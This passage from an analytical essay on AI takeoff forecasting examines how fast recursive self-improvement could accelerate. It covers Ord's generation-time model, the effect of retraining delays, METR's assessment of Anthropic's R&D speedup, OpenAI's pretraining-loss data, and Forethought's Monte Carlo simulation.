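Patel also suggests that major discoveries may need less originality than they seem. According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because researchers already knew about attention and its advantages. An AI that persistently combined ideas from neighbouring fields might have found it. This is plausible but relies on hindsight, because in 2015 nobody knew which of the many possible combinations would matter or how much compute each one deserved.

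In the Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert instead expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Lambert accepts that AI will automate much of the engineering and the simpler research. But AI agents are good at improving a single metric, and a better score often doesn't make a model more useful to the people who work with it. Lambert writes that in the later phases of training, over 90 percent of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together when no single score measures their success.

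Lambert's other arguments are weaker. One is that a researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI systems could take over some of that planning, although Lambert expects them to hit the same limit. By September 2026, Lambert was describing leading companies with thousands of agents working "fairly productively" (*Where I stand on RSI*, 2026), so the limit was evidently higher than the example suggests. Lambert also expects people to keep control of research budgets worth billions of dollars. That would slow research, but companies under competitive pressure might choose to give up that control.

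The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify. That would leave people with the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks, such as deciding what the tasks should be. As a precedent, many software companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and the benefits to users remain unclear. AI may help AI research more than it helps ordinary software development, because a faster training method is valuable even if customers never notice it.

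The two sides disagree largely because they have different improvements in mind. Patel's argument is strongest for training efficiency, where a company can measure how much compute a new method saves, while Lambert's is strongest for the general usefulness of the finished model. In Bodkin's terms, AI can get quick feedback on small-scale gains and on transfer, but not on validity. Patel accepts part of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he says that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs.

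The important question for takeoff is whether models trained more efficiently also become better researchers. A company could test this by giving successive models the same open-ended research projects, letting them choose the problem, and having experienced researchers judge the results some months later. If the models' training scores rose much faster than the quality of their research, Lambert's friction would be affecting the feedback loop itself. If both rose together, the friction would mostly affect how useful AI was outside that loop.

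## The time needed for one round of improvement

A more efficient training method doesn't help AI researchers until someone trains a new model with it and deploys that model. The smooth growth equation leaves out this delay. Its rate of improvement at any moment depends on algorithmic efficiency at that same moment, so a new method speeds up research as soon as someone shows that it works.

The omission matters little when progress is slow. If the wait is three months and efficiency doubles every six months, the AI researchers at work are half a doubling behind the best known methods, and the company's chips run about 30 percent fewer of them than the equation implies. If efficiency doubles every month, they are three doublings behind, and the chips run an eighth as many as the equation implies. As progress accelerates and doublings take days or hours, the gap grows without limit.

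### What fills a generation

Besides the experiments and the training run, the generation time includes testing the new model and moving the AI researchers over to it. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put the gap between successive frontier models at one to two years, so a three-month training run was a small part of the cycle. Burtsev assumes a gain in capability takes half a year to affect research, but offers this as a plausible figure, not a measurement.

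Some kinds of improvement take much longer than others. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the time for one round at seconds for changes to the software around a finished model, months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Ord compares the process to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to travel that distance each time. Steps of several months, unlike these, are too long to ignore.

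### Ord's argument

Ord replaces the smooth equation with one that moves forward a generation at a time:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

A_n is the level of AI after *n* generations, and f(A_n) is the gain that AI at that level produces in the next generation. If the gain is the square of the level and AI starts at 1, the next five generations reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity in the time one generation takes, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

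In the step-by-step version of the model, AI capability stays finite after any finite number of generations, however steep the improvement rule, because each generation adds a finite amount. Capability could become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations took place before then.

That requires generations to get shorter. Let T_n be the length of generation *n*. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

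- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over fitting endless steps into a limited time.
- The gains add up to more than any finite number.

If all the rounds of improvement together take a finite amount of time, and AI's level rises without limit over the generations, then every generation is complete by a certain date and AI has passed every finite level by then. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many generations are complete by any given date. If the levels have an upper bound, AI never passes it.

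Generation time has to approach zero quickly. The table shows four cases in which the first generation takes six months.

| Length of each generation | Gain in each generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | AI doubles | Exponential growth |
| Always 6 months | AI doubles, then quadruples, then improves eightfold, and so on | Faster than exponential, but never infinite |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on (6/*n*) | AI doubles | Faster than exponential, but never infinite |
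| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on (halving) | AI improves by the same fixed amount | Infinite after 12 months |

If generation *n* takes 6/*n* months, the first 12,000 generations take about five years, but the total time grows without limit as more generations are added. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year, and even a constant gain per generation is enough for singular growth. The physicist and AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a similar case in 1985. If AI designers take two years to double the speed of computers and then run on the faster machines, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

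A smooth equation can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. One example is dA/dt = A · ln A, which could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Such growth is a narrow special case in smooth models, and Jones's equation with constant exponents cannot produce it, because growth is singular (infinite in finite time) whenever *r* is above 1. When improvement comes in generations, accelerating growth is normally faster than exponential but finite, and is singular only in special cases.

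Whether AI becomes infinite in a finite time is a poor guide to how fast it grows. Ord contrasts two extreme processes. For illustration, AI starts at 1 in both, and the first generation takes a year. In the first process, generation *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies AI by 2 to the power of its current level. AI never becomes infinite, but after just over two years it reaches a number with 620 digits. In the second, generation *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n*. AI becomes infinite, but only after about a hundred years.

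Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can approach zero, and expects it to have a minimum. If each generation improved AI by a constant proportion, the growth rate would rise as automation shortened the generations, then level off once they could get no shorter. Growth would then be exponential and fast until AI neared some ceiling, when the growth rate would fall. While the growth rate was still rising, a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time might fit the data well. Measurements over a limited period can't show which kind of growth is under way, because that depends on how generation time changes later. A forecast therefore depends as much on how short generations can become as on the returns to research.

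### A fixed delay on every doubling

The calculation that treats each doubling of software as a stage shows how a minimum time per round would affect a takeoff. With *r* = 1.2 and a first doubling of three months, an infinite series of doublings would finish in about 27 months. Suppose the company also needs one month after each doubling to train, test and deploy the improved system, and research stops during that month.

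| Doublings | Improvement | No delay | One month's delay per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8-fold | 8 months | 11 months |
| 10 | about a thousandfold | 19 months | 29 months |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 25 months | 45 months |
| 30 | about a billionfold | 27 months | 57 months |
| Endless | infinite | 27 months | never |

The research time needed for each doubling shrinks towards zero, but the one-month delay remains, so growth approaches one doubling a month. At that rate, efficiency grows 4,096-fold in a year, compared with fourfold at the six-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson estimated for 2025. If takeoff ends after ten doublings, the delay makes it about 50% longer.

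A fixed delay has the largest proportional effect on the fastest takeoffs. Ten doublings take 20 months instead of 10 at *r* = 2, and 170 months instead of 160 at *r* = 0.7. Forecasts that leave out the delay exaggerate how much the speed of takeoff depends on *r*. If the delay were three months per doubling, ten doublings at *r* = 1.2 would take about four years, and growth would approach 16-fold a year.

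A company could eventually progress faster by putting more than one doubling into each generation. In the example, deploying the tenth doubling takes a month and finding the eleventh then takes 0.94 months, for a total of 1.94. If the company instead looks for the eleventh before deploying the tenth, it has half as many AI researchers for the search, which takes 1.89 months. From then on, deploying two doublings at once saves time, and later three or more. The gain per generation then keeps rising, so growth never settles at one doubling a month.

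### Research that continues during the delay

Real companies don't stop research while a model trains. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay of this kind to Jones's equation:

growth rate of A at time t = θ · [c · A(t − D)]^λ · A(t)^(−β)

Today's AI researchers run on the software of D months ago, but the difficulty of finding the next improvement depends on today's software. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay, however short, rules out singular growth. Over the next D months, the supply of AI labour depends only on software that already exists, so efficiency can rise by only a finite amount. The same is true of each later period of D months.

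If *r* is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. The number of doublings achieved so far eventually grows by a factor of *r* every D months. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an *r* of 1.39, a delay of three months and software that starts out doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months. The number of doublings eventually doubles every 6.4 months. Without the delay, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in under 16 months and become infinite in the seventeenth month. Solving the equation with the delay gives a thousandfold rise after about 33 months, about twice as long, and a millionfold rise after about 43 months.

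Burtsev finds the same limit in a different model. The delay caps how fast improvements can amplify themselves but doesn't affect whether they do. In Jones's equation, the cap is a factor of *r* per delay. With an *r* of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, an extra gain of 10 percent today can lead to at most about 12 percent half a year later, however many chips and researchers the company adds. The company can raise the cap only by shortening the delay or increasing *r*.

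### Does retraining from scratch block acceleration?

Forethought examined the largest fixed block of time, the long training run. Its simplest calculation divides a generation into two steps, improving the software and then training a new model. Under its central assumptions, the pace of progress without retraining doubles after about five doublings of software, which corresponds to an *r* of 1.25 if λ is 1. With retraining, the pace doubles only when both steps take half as long. Five doublings of software halve the first step. To halve the second, the company uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios the most, because if one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, two are now needed.

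Forethought's spreadsheet model gives a much larger effect. In its scenario, AI takes over research suddenly, at a time when algorithms would double in efficiency about once a month. The company uses half of its training compute to look for better algorithms and half to keep retraining the AI. The table gives the number of months until the level of software in the model becomes infinite.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
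|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles the length of the takeoff if the first training run takes 30 days and triples it if that run takes 100. The simpler calculation gives an increase of only 20 percent because it assumes that the company has already been shortening its training runs as automation sped up research. The more suddenly AI takes over research, the more retraining slows later progress. Forethought concludes that retraining would delay an acceleration but not prevent it. It also concludes that a takeoff of less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still last about 100 days, unless AI can improve a great deal between runs. Forethought presents the whole analysis as a rough note.

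In the spreadsheets, software can reach infinity on a finite date because training can get faster without limit. Ord's floor would prevent this, but its effect on a real takeoff depends on how long it is. If training time halves with every six doublings of software, a 90-day run falls to 30 days after about ten doublings and to one day after about 39. In a takeoff of twenty doublings, a one-month floor would therefore take effect halfway through, while a one-day floor would hardly matter. Forethought's calculation also assumes that a company can finish half the computation in half the time. If too much of a training run must happen in sequence, retraining could slow progress far more than these figures suggest.

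### Shorter runs and updates without retraining

The length of a training run is partly a choice. Eth and Davidson point out that companies weigh the value of finishing early against the price of compute, and that rapid progress would favour shorter runs because a model would soon be out of date. In their example, a company whose runs take two months makes training 30 times as efficient. It could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Each generation would then improve by less than if the company had kept two-month runs.

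A company can also improve an AI system without training a new one. It can write better prompts, give the system better tools, fine-tune it briefly or make the finished model run faster, and AI researchers can benefit within days or minutes. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved performance in a particular domain as much as five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundred times would. Ord doubts that such changes could sustain an intelligence explosion, because they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the possible improvements would soon run out if the model stayed the same. It isn't clear from this evidence whether he is right, since a large gain in one domain may not make AI a better researcher and may not be repeatable.

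Training time limits the acceleration only if the fast improvements could not sustain it alone. Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by 0.5 percent directly, by 0.3 percent through better prompts and tools, and by 0.4 percent through newly trained models. The total is 1.2, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. Without the new models the total is only 0.8, so progress slows between training runs, and the acceleration can go no faster than training allows. The few late neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor held back the whole reaction in the same way. If prompts and tools contributed 0.6 instead of 0.3, the fast improvements would total 1.1, and progress could accelerate even if the company never trained another model. The proof by Li and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that all feedback through AI labour passes through the delay.

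### Overlapping generations

Companies can also start one training run before the last has finished. If each run takes three months and a new one starts every month, AI researchers get a better model every month. But each model contains only ideas that were ready when its run began, so an improvement still takes at least three months to help with research. If the three overlapping runs share the same chips, each gets only a third of the compute. Overlap makes progress smoother and shortens the wait for the next run to start, but the length of each run still limits acceleration.

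The time between model releases is therefore a poor measure of generation time. It would understate generation time at a company with overlapping runs, and overstate it at one whose AI researchers use new models before their public release. A better measure would be the time from the first successful test of an improvement to the day AI researchers begin working with a model that includes it. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

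## What has been measured inside AI companies

Most parameters in takeoff models come from other fields of software, from surveys or from guesses. AI companies have better data, and some of it became public in November 2026. METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Both show progress getting faster, but neither directly measures the feedback that determines whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of people and chips stayed constant.

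### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

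METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, an ECI of 154. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that the rate of progress had probably about doubled on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

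The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that recent internal models raised the estimate from an earlier 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could also fit a one-time jump with no lasting change of pace. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Measuring generation time would require the same date.

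Other ways of analysing the same scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the speedup was 1.4. METR suggested that this is lower than 1.9 either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the 1.9 partly an artefact, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the top score on many benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to see. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has the same problem with public models.

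It is also hard to tell a faster pace, which adds to the level of AI every year, from a jump, which adds to it once. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Even on this reading, most of the change of pace remains.

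### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that AI use caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but said this was substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the rate would have been 1.2 without the additional AI help, so that help made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers told METR of early signs that this might change soon.

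The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Around 2024, OpenAI began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to train models at large scale to reason before they answer. Its pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, so it may have benefited from the same method later. Epoch AI dates the earlier change to April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent. Coding agents were far too weak at the time to have caused it.

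This history shows that a company's rate of progress can double without AI doing much of the research. It does not show that this happened again at Anthropic, and METR saw evidence on the question that nostalgebraist did not, but readers cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are the most important inputs to takeoff models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a conclusion the public has to take largely on trust.

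METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Anthropic withdrew midway from a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. This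 agreement adds little evidence because METR and Anthropic used much of the same data.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first phase of training, before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures as log-perplexity and proposed that developers use them as a shared measure of progress. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

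METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. A company can lower its loss by finding better algorithms or by using more compute, and it can do either in bursts. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and solved the problem in early 2026. On this account, OpenAI could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and use chips it had been unable to use well for pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around that time as two years of research coming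 to fruition together. gw considers the pretraining fix the leading explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is the whole story.

To see how large such a burst could be, suppose a company's supply of chips grows fourfold a year, or two doublings, but for two years it cannot train larger models. It then has four doublings of unused compute. If it uses all of that over the next six months, plus the one doubling from new chips that arrive in that time, the compute in its training runs grows by five doublings in half a year. This is five times the usual rate, even though research has not sped up.

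OpenAI's numbers give this explanation some support. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08, as much as the slow trend line falls in more than three and a half years. Loss therefore seems to have hardly improved between GPT-4 and the break, so the sevenfold figure compares a period of rapid improvement with one of almost none. The test also uses text from OpenAI's own code, so if the company trained its newer models on more code, loss could have fallen faster on this test than on other kinds of writing.

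Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes AI useful for research. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a second phase of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, points out that this phase does not affect pretraining loss.

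Conversely, loss can improve suddenly while benchmark scores do not. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but two broader capability indices did not. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use a longer output, such as a long chain of reasoning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual research. If AI's usefulness as a researcher follows the broader indices, the break in loss has so far done little to strengthen the feedback loop.

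### Where the 15 and 9 percent come from

Measuring the feedback requires relating AI's level to research productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues do with the ECI. By their calibration, acceleration is self-sustaining if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9 percent per point.

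The threshold follows from the condition that total feedback must exceed one. If *s* is the proportional gain in research productivity per ECI point, progress accelerates when:

ln(1 + s) > β/h

β, as before, measures how much harder improvements get as efficiency rises, and *h* is the number of ECI points that a company gains from a unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, with training compute held constant. The right-hand side is the added difficulty per point, and a threshold of 15 percent puts it at 0.14. For illustration, if each doubling of efficiency added three points, research would have to become about 52 percent more productive with each doubling just to keep the growth rate steady. A forecaster who thinks that ideas get harder to find more slowly, or that better algorithms raise the score more, will get a lower threshold.

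Cunningham and colleagues get the 9 percent figure by comparing the increase in engineers' productivity that companies report with the rise in the ECI over the same period. Research productivity doubles every eight ECI points at 9 percent per point, and every five at 15 percent.

Reported speedups are a weak basis for such a calculation. Anthropic wrote that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but that this almost certainly overstated the true gain. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from the same figure that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Over a rise of 24 points, an eightfold gain is 9 percent per point, while a twofold gain is only 3 percent.

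Both figures are also averages. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return per point has been rising, so the latest points may have brought well over 9 percent. They conclude that the loop was probably below the threshold in September 2026, but do not rule out its crossing the threshold soon.

### A doubled rate with feedback below the threshold

METR's finding is about how much faster Anthropic was progressing than before, while the 15 percent threshold is about whether each gain in capability makes the next one come faster, with people and chips held constant. A company could therefore have doubled its rate of progress and still be below the threshold.

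Suppose AI has doubled a company's pace from 15 points a year to 30, and the company then stops adding staff and chips. Each point makes further research 15 percent harder. The table shows what happens next.

| Productivity gained per point | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|
| 9% | Falls back to 15 points a year after seven and a half months |
| 15% | Stays at 30 points a year |
| 18% | Rises to 60 points a year after about eight months |

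On the first day, all three companies look the same. An outside evaluator who measured only their pace would report that it had doubled at each company.

In practice, companies keep adding chips and staff, so the pace need not fall back. In Jones's equation, feedback below the threshold amplifies the growth that these outside inputs would produce on their own. At 9 percent per point, better AI offsets about 62 percent of the rising difficulty. Algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.62), or about 2.6, times as fast as with no feedback, and would hold that rate as long as outside inputs kept growing. If algorithms and training compute had each previously supplied half of the growth in AI capability, overall progress would be 1.8 times as fast.

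That is close to METR's estimate. The match is partly luck, because the equation describes the long run and Anthropic's rate rose within about a year. Still, a fairly strong loop below the threshold would produce roughly a doubling. Finding out whether the loop is above the threshold requires seeing how the rate changes next.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, draws a more dramatic conclusion from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves far more.

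Training compute has not been growing faster, so better algorithms have to account for the whole increase in the pace of progress. If compute and algorithms each used to contribute one doubling of effective compute a year, twice the pace means four doublings a year. Compute still contributes one, so algorithms have to contribute three, or three times as many as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of the total, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has sped up by a factor of about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate and the share due to AI are both uncertain.

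In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights labour and experimental compute equally, labour then has to rise by the square of that speedup, a factor of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers were working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. The company's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but self-reports can easily be too high, as the figures for lines of code show.

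Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. In a simple version of the calculation, this requires the pace to double with each "old year" of progress, meaning the amount that used to take a year. Starting at twice the old pace, the first old year takes six months, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks, so an endless series fits into twelve months. In METR's data, however, the pace doubled only once over about two old years of progress. If that continued, the series would take about twenty months. If the pace rose by 20 percent per old year, the series would take three years.

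The requirement can also be stated using the ECI calibration. According to dprkay, the recent trend in METR's graph rises by 29 ECI points a year, so a year of progress at the old pace was about 15 points. At 15 percent per point, research becomes about eight times as hard over 15 points. To offset this and also double the pace, research productivity would have to rise sixteenfold, or by about 20 percent per point. Growth in chips and staff would lower this figure somewhat, but it is still more than twice the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues.

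Cotra's own numbers do not clearly show compounding that strong. If the entire tenfold speedup of researchers had come within the past year, while Anthropic's score rose by 29 points, the speedup would average about 8 percent per point, close to the earlier estimate of 9. The true average is probably lower, since some of the speedup must have come before October 2025. The extrapolation therefore requires the speedup per point to rise well above its recent average. It may, because automating the last few tasks in a project speeds up the work far more than automating the first ones, but Cotra's argument needs to establish that it will.

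### Naam's objections

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, takes the opposite view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He expects progress to stay extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, without a sudden explosion.

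AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but Naam argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks forecasters rely on, and that impressive gains on AI metrics bring sharply diminishing returns in practice. Naam also argues that keeping up the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, and that as ideas get harder to find, companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

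Cotra makes the same point about harder ideas, so the two disagree more about the size of the feedback than about how it works. Naam's figure is also much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who think raising the return from 9 to 15 percent per point would be enough. Such differences come partly from how engineers' productivity translates into research output. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, making engineers 9 percent more productive speeds up research by only about 4.4 percent. The loop would then need to be more than three times as strong to reach 15 percent. A lower estimate of how much AI helps engineers could raise the requirement into Naam's range.

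Later evidence has weakened one argument in Naam's September 2026 essay, that there were no signs of acceleration. Six weeks after the essay was published, METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had about doubled, and according to nostalgebraist the change is visible even without the internal models. Naam had warned that better data could change the picture and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. METR's finding is compatible with the claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because the rate of progress can double with feedback below the threshold. The claim that the loop is too weak by a factor of ten is harder to defend. In Jones's equation, a loop at a tenth of the required strength would eventually make algorithms improve only 11 percent faster than with no feedback, so nearly all of Anthropic's acceleration would need another cause, such as the one nostalgebraist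 proposes.

### Data that would separate the two views

Cunningham and colleagues list three measurements that AI companies could make and publish: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing; how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research; and how much AI contributes to research, for example its share of technical advances. These, together with repeated measurements of how much each new model speeds up research, would distinguish Cotra's forecast from Naam's.

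| Measurement | If the loop sustains itself | If it is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Keeps rising faster than growth in staff and experimental compute can explain | Levels off, or rises only with staff and compute |
| Research productivity gained per ECI point | Above the threshold, about 15%, and staying there | Below the threshold, or above it only briefly |
| AI's share of technical advances | Grows among the most valuable advances too | Grows mainly among small, easily tested ones |
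| Research spending | Progress speeds up even where experimental compute per researcher falls | Progress slows as experimental compute runs short |

Efficiency growth is the most direct of these measurements, and METR has already seen Anthropic's estimates of it, which the company redacted. A single figure would not be enough, because a new method such as large-scale reinforcement learning can raise the growth rate once without making it continue to rise. Estimates for several generations of models would show whether the rate was still rising after the method had spread.

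Productivity per point is harder to measure, since staff no longer want to work without AI. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning research projects to teams using either its newest model or the previous one, with equal compute for experiments, and comparing how much they achieve. If the two models were five ECI points apart, a productivity gain of 9 percent per point would make the teams with the newer model about 1.5 times as productive, while 18 percent would make them about 2.3 times as productive. Even a fairly small trial might detect that difference if it lasted long enough for the teams to complete research and not just write more code.

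## How sensitive the forecasts are, and how past ones fared

Companies have published so few measurements that forecasters usually give each parameter a range instead of a single value. They then run the model many times, each time with values drawn at random from the ranges, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. The forecast probability of an event is the share of runs in which it happens. That probability can depend heavily on where the forecasters set the ends of each range.

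### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's August 2025 simulation starts on the day a company fully automates AI research, which Forethought defines as being able to replace every human researcher with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold at the start, then grows in proportion to the level of software, while compute stays constant. Labour and experimental compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, so scarce compute never completely stops an acceleration.

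The calculation moves forward one doubling of software at a time:

next doubling time = this doubling time × 2^(p·(1/r − 1))

Here *r* already allows for the fixed supply of experimental compute, and *p* measures how well research labour works in parallel. Each doubling also lowers *r* by a constant amount, chosen so that *r* reaches zero when software hits an assumed ceiling. Three inputs drive the results:

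| Input | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 to 32 times | Surveys of AI researchers, lists of possible gains, a simple economic model |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | Past growth of research effort and software, with adjustments |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 factors of ten | A comparison with human learning, plus guesses about what lies beyond it |

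The simulation gives every doubling within a range the same probability, so an initial speedup between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The median initial speedup is 8, and the median *r* is 1.2.

Forethought reports the results in years of AI progress at recent rates. One such year is roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). For scale, the first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2.

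| Amount of progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. It concludes more broadly that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. Using the model, it roughly calculates a 20 percent chance of a takeoff faster than the median one in *AI 2027*.

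### Which guesses matter most

The one-year figures depend almost entirely on the initial speedup. Forethought assumes that software and compute each supplied half of recent progress, so with compute fixed, software must improve six times as fast to produce three years' worth of progress in one year, and twenty times as fast to produce ten. If the initial speedup stayed constant, the range from 2 to 32 would give a 60 percent chance of at least three years' progress in one year and a 17 percent chance of at least ten. The full simulation gives similar figures, 57 and 18 percent, because over a year the runs in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out those in which it slows.

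On the same simple calculation, lowering the top of that range from 32 to 16 would cut the chance of three years' progress to 47 percent and the chance of ten years' progress to zero. The evidence can't rule out either range. Forethought cites five researchers whose estimates of how much full automation would speed up overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. When the researchers estimated each source of speedup separately and combined the results, their typical estimate rose from 5 to 14 times.

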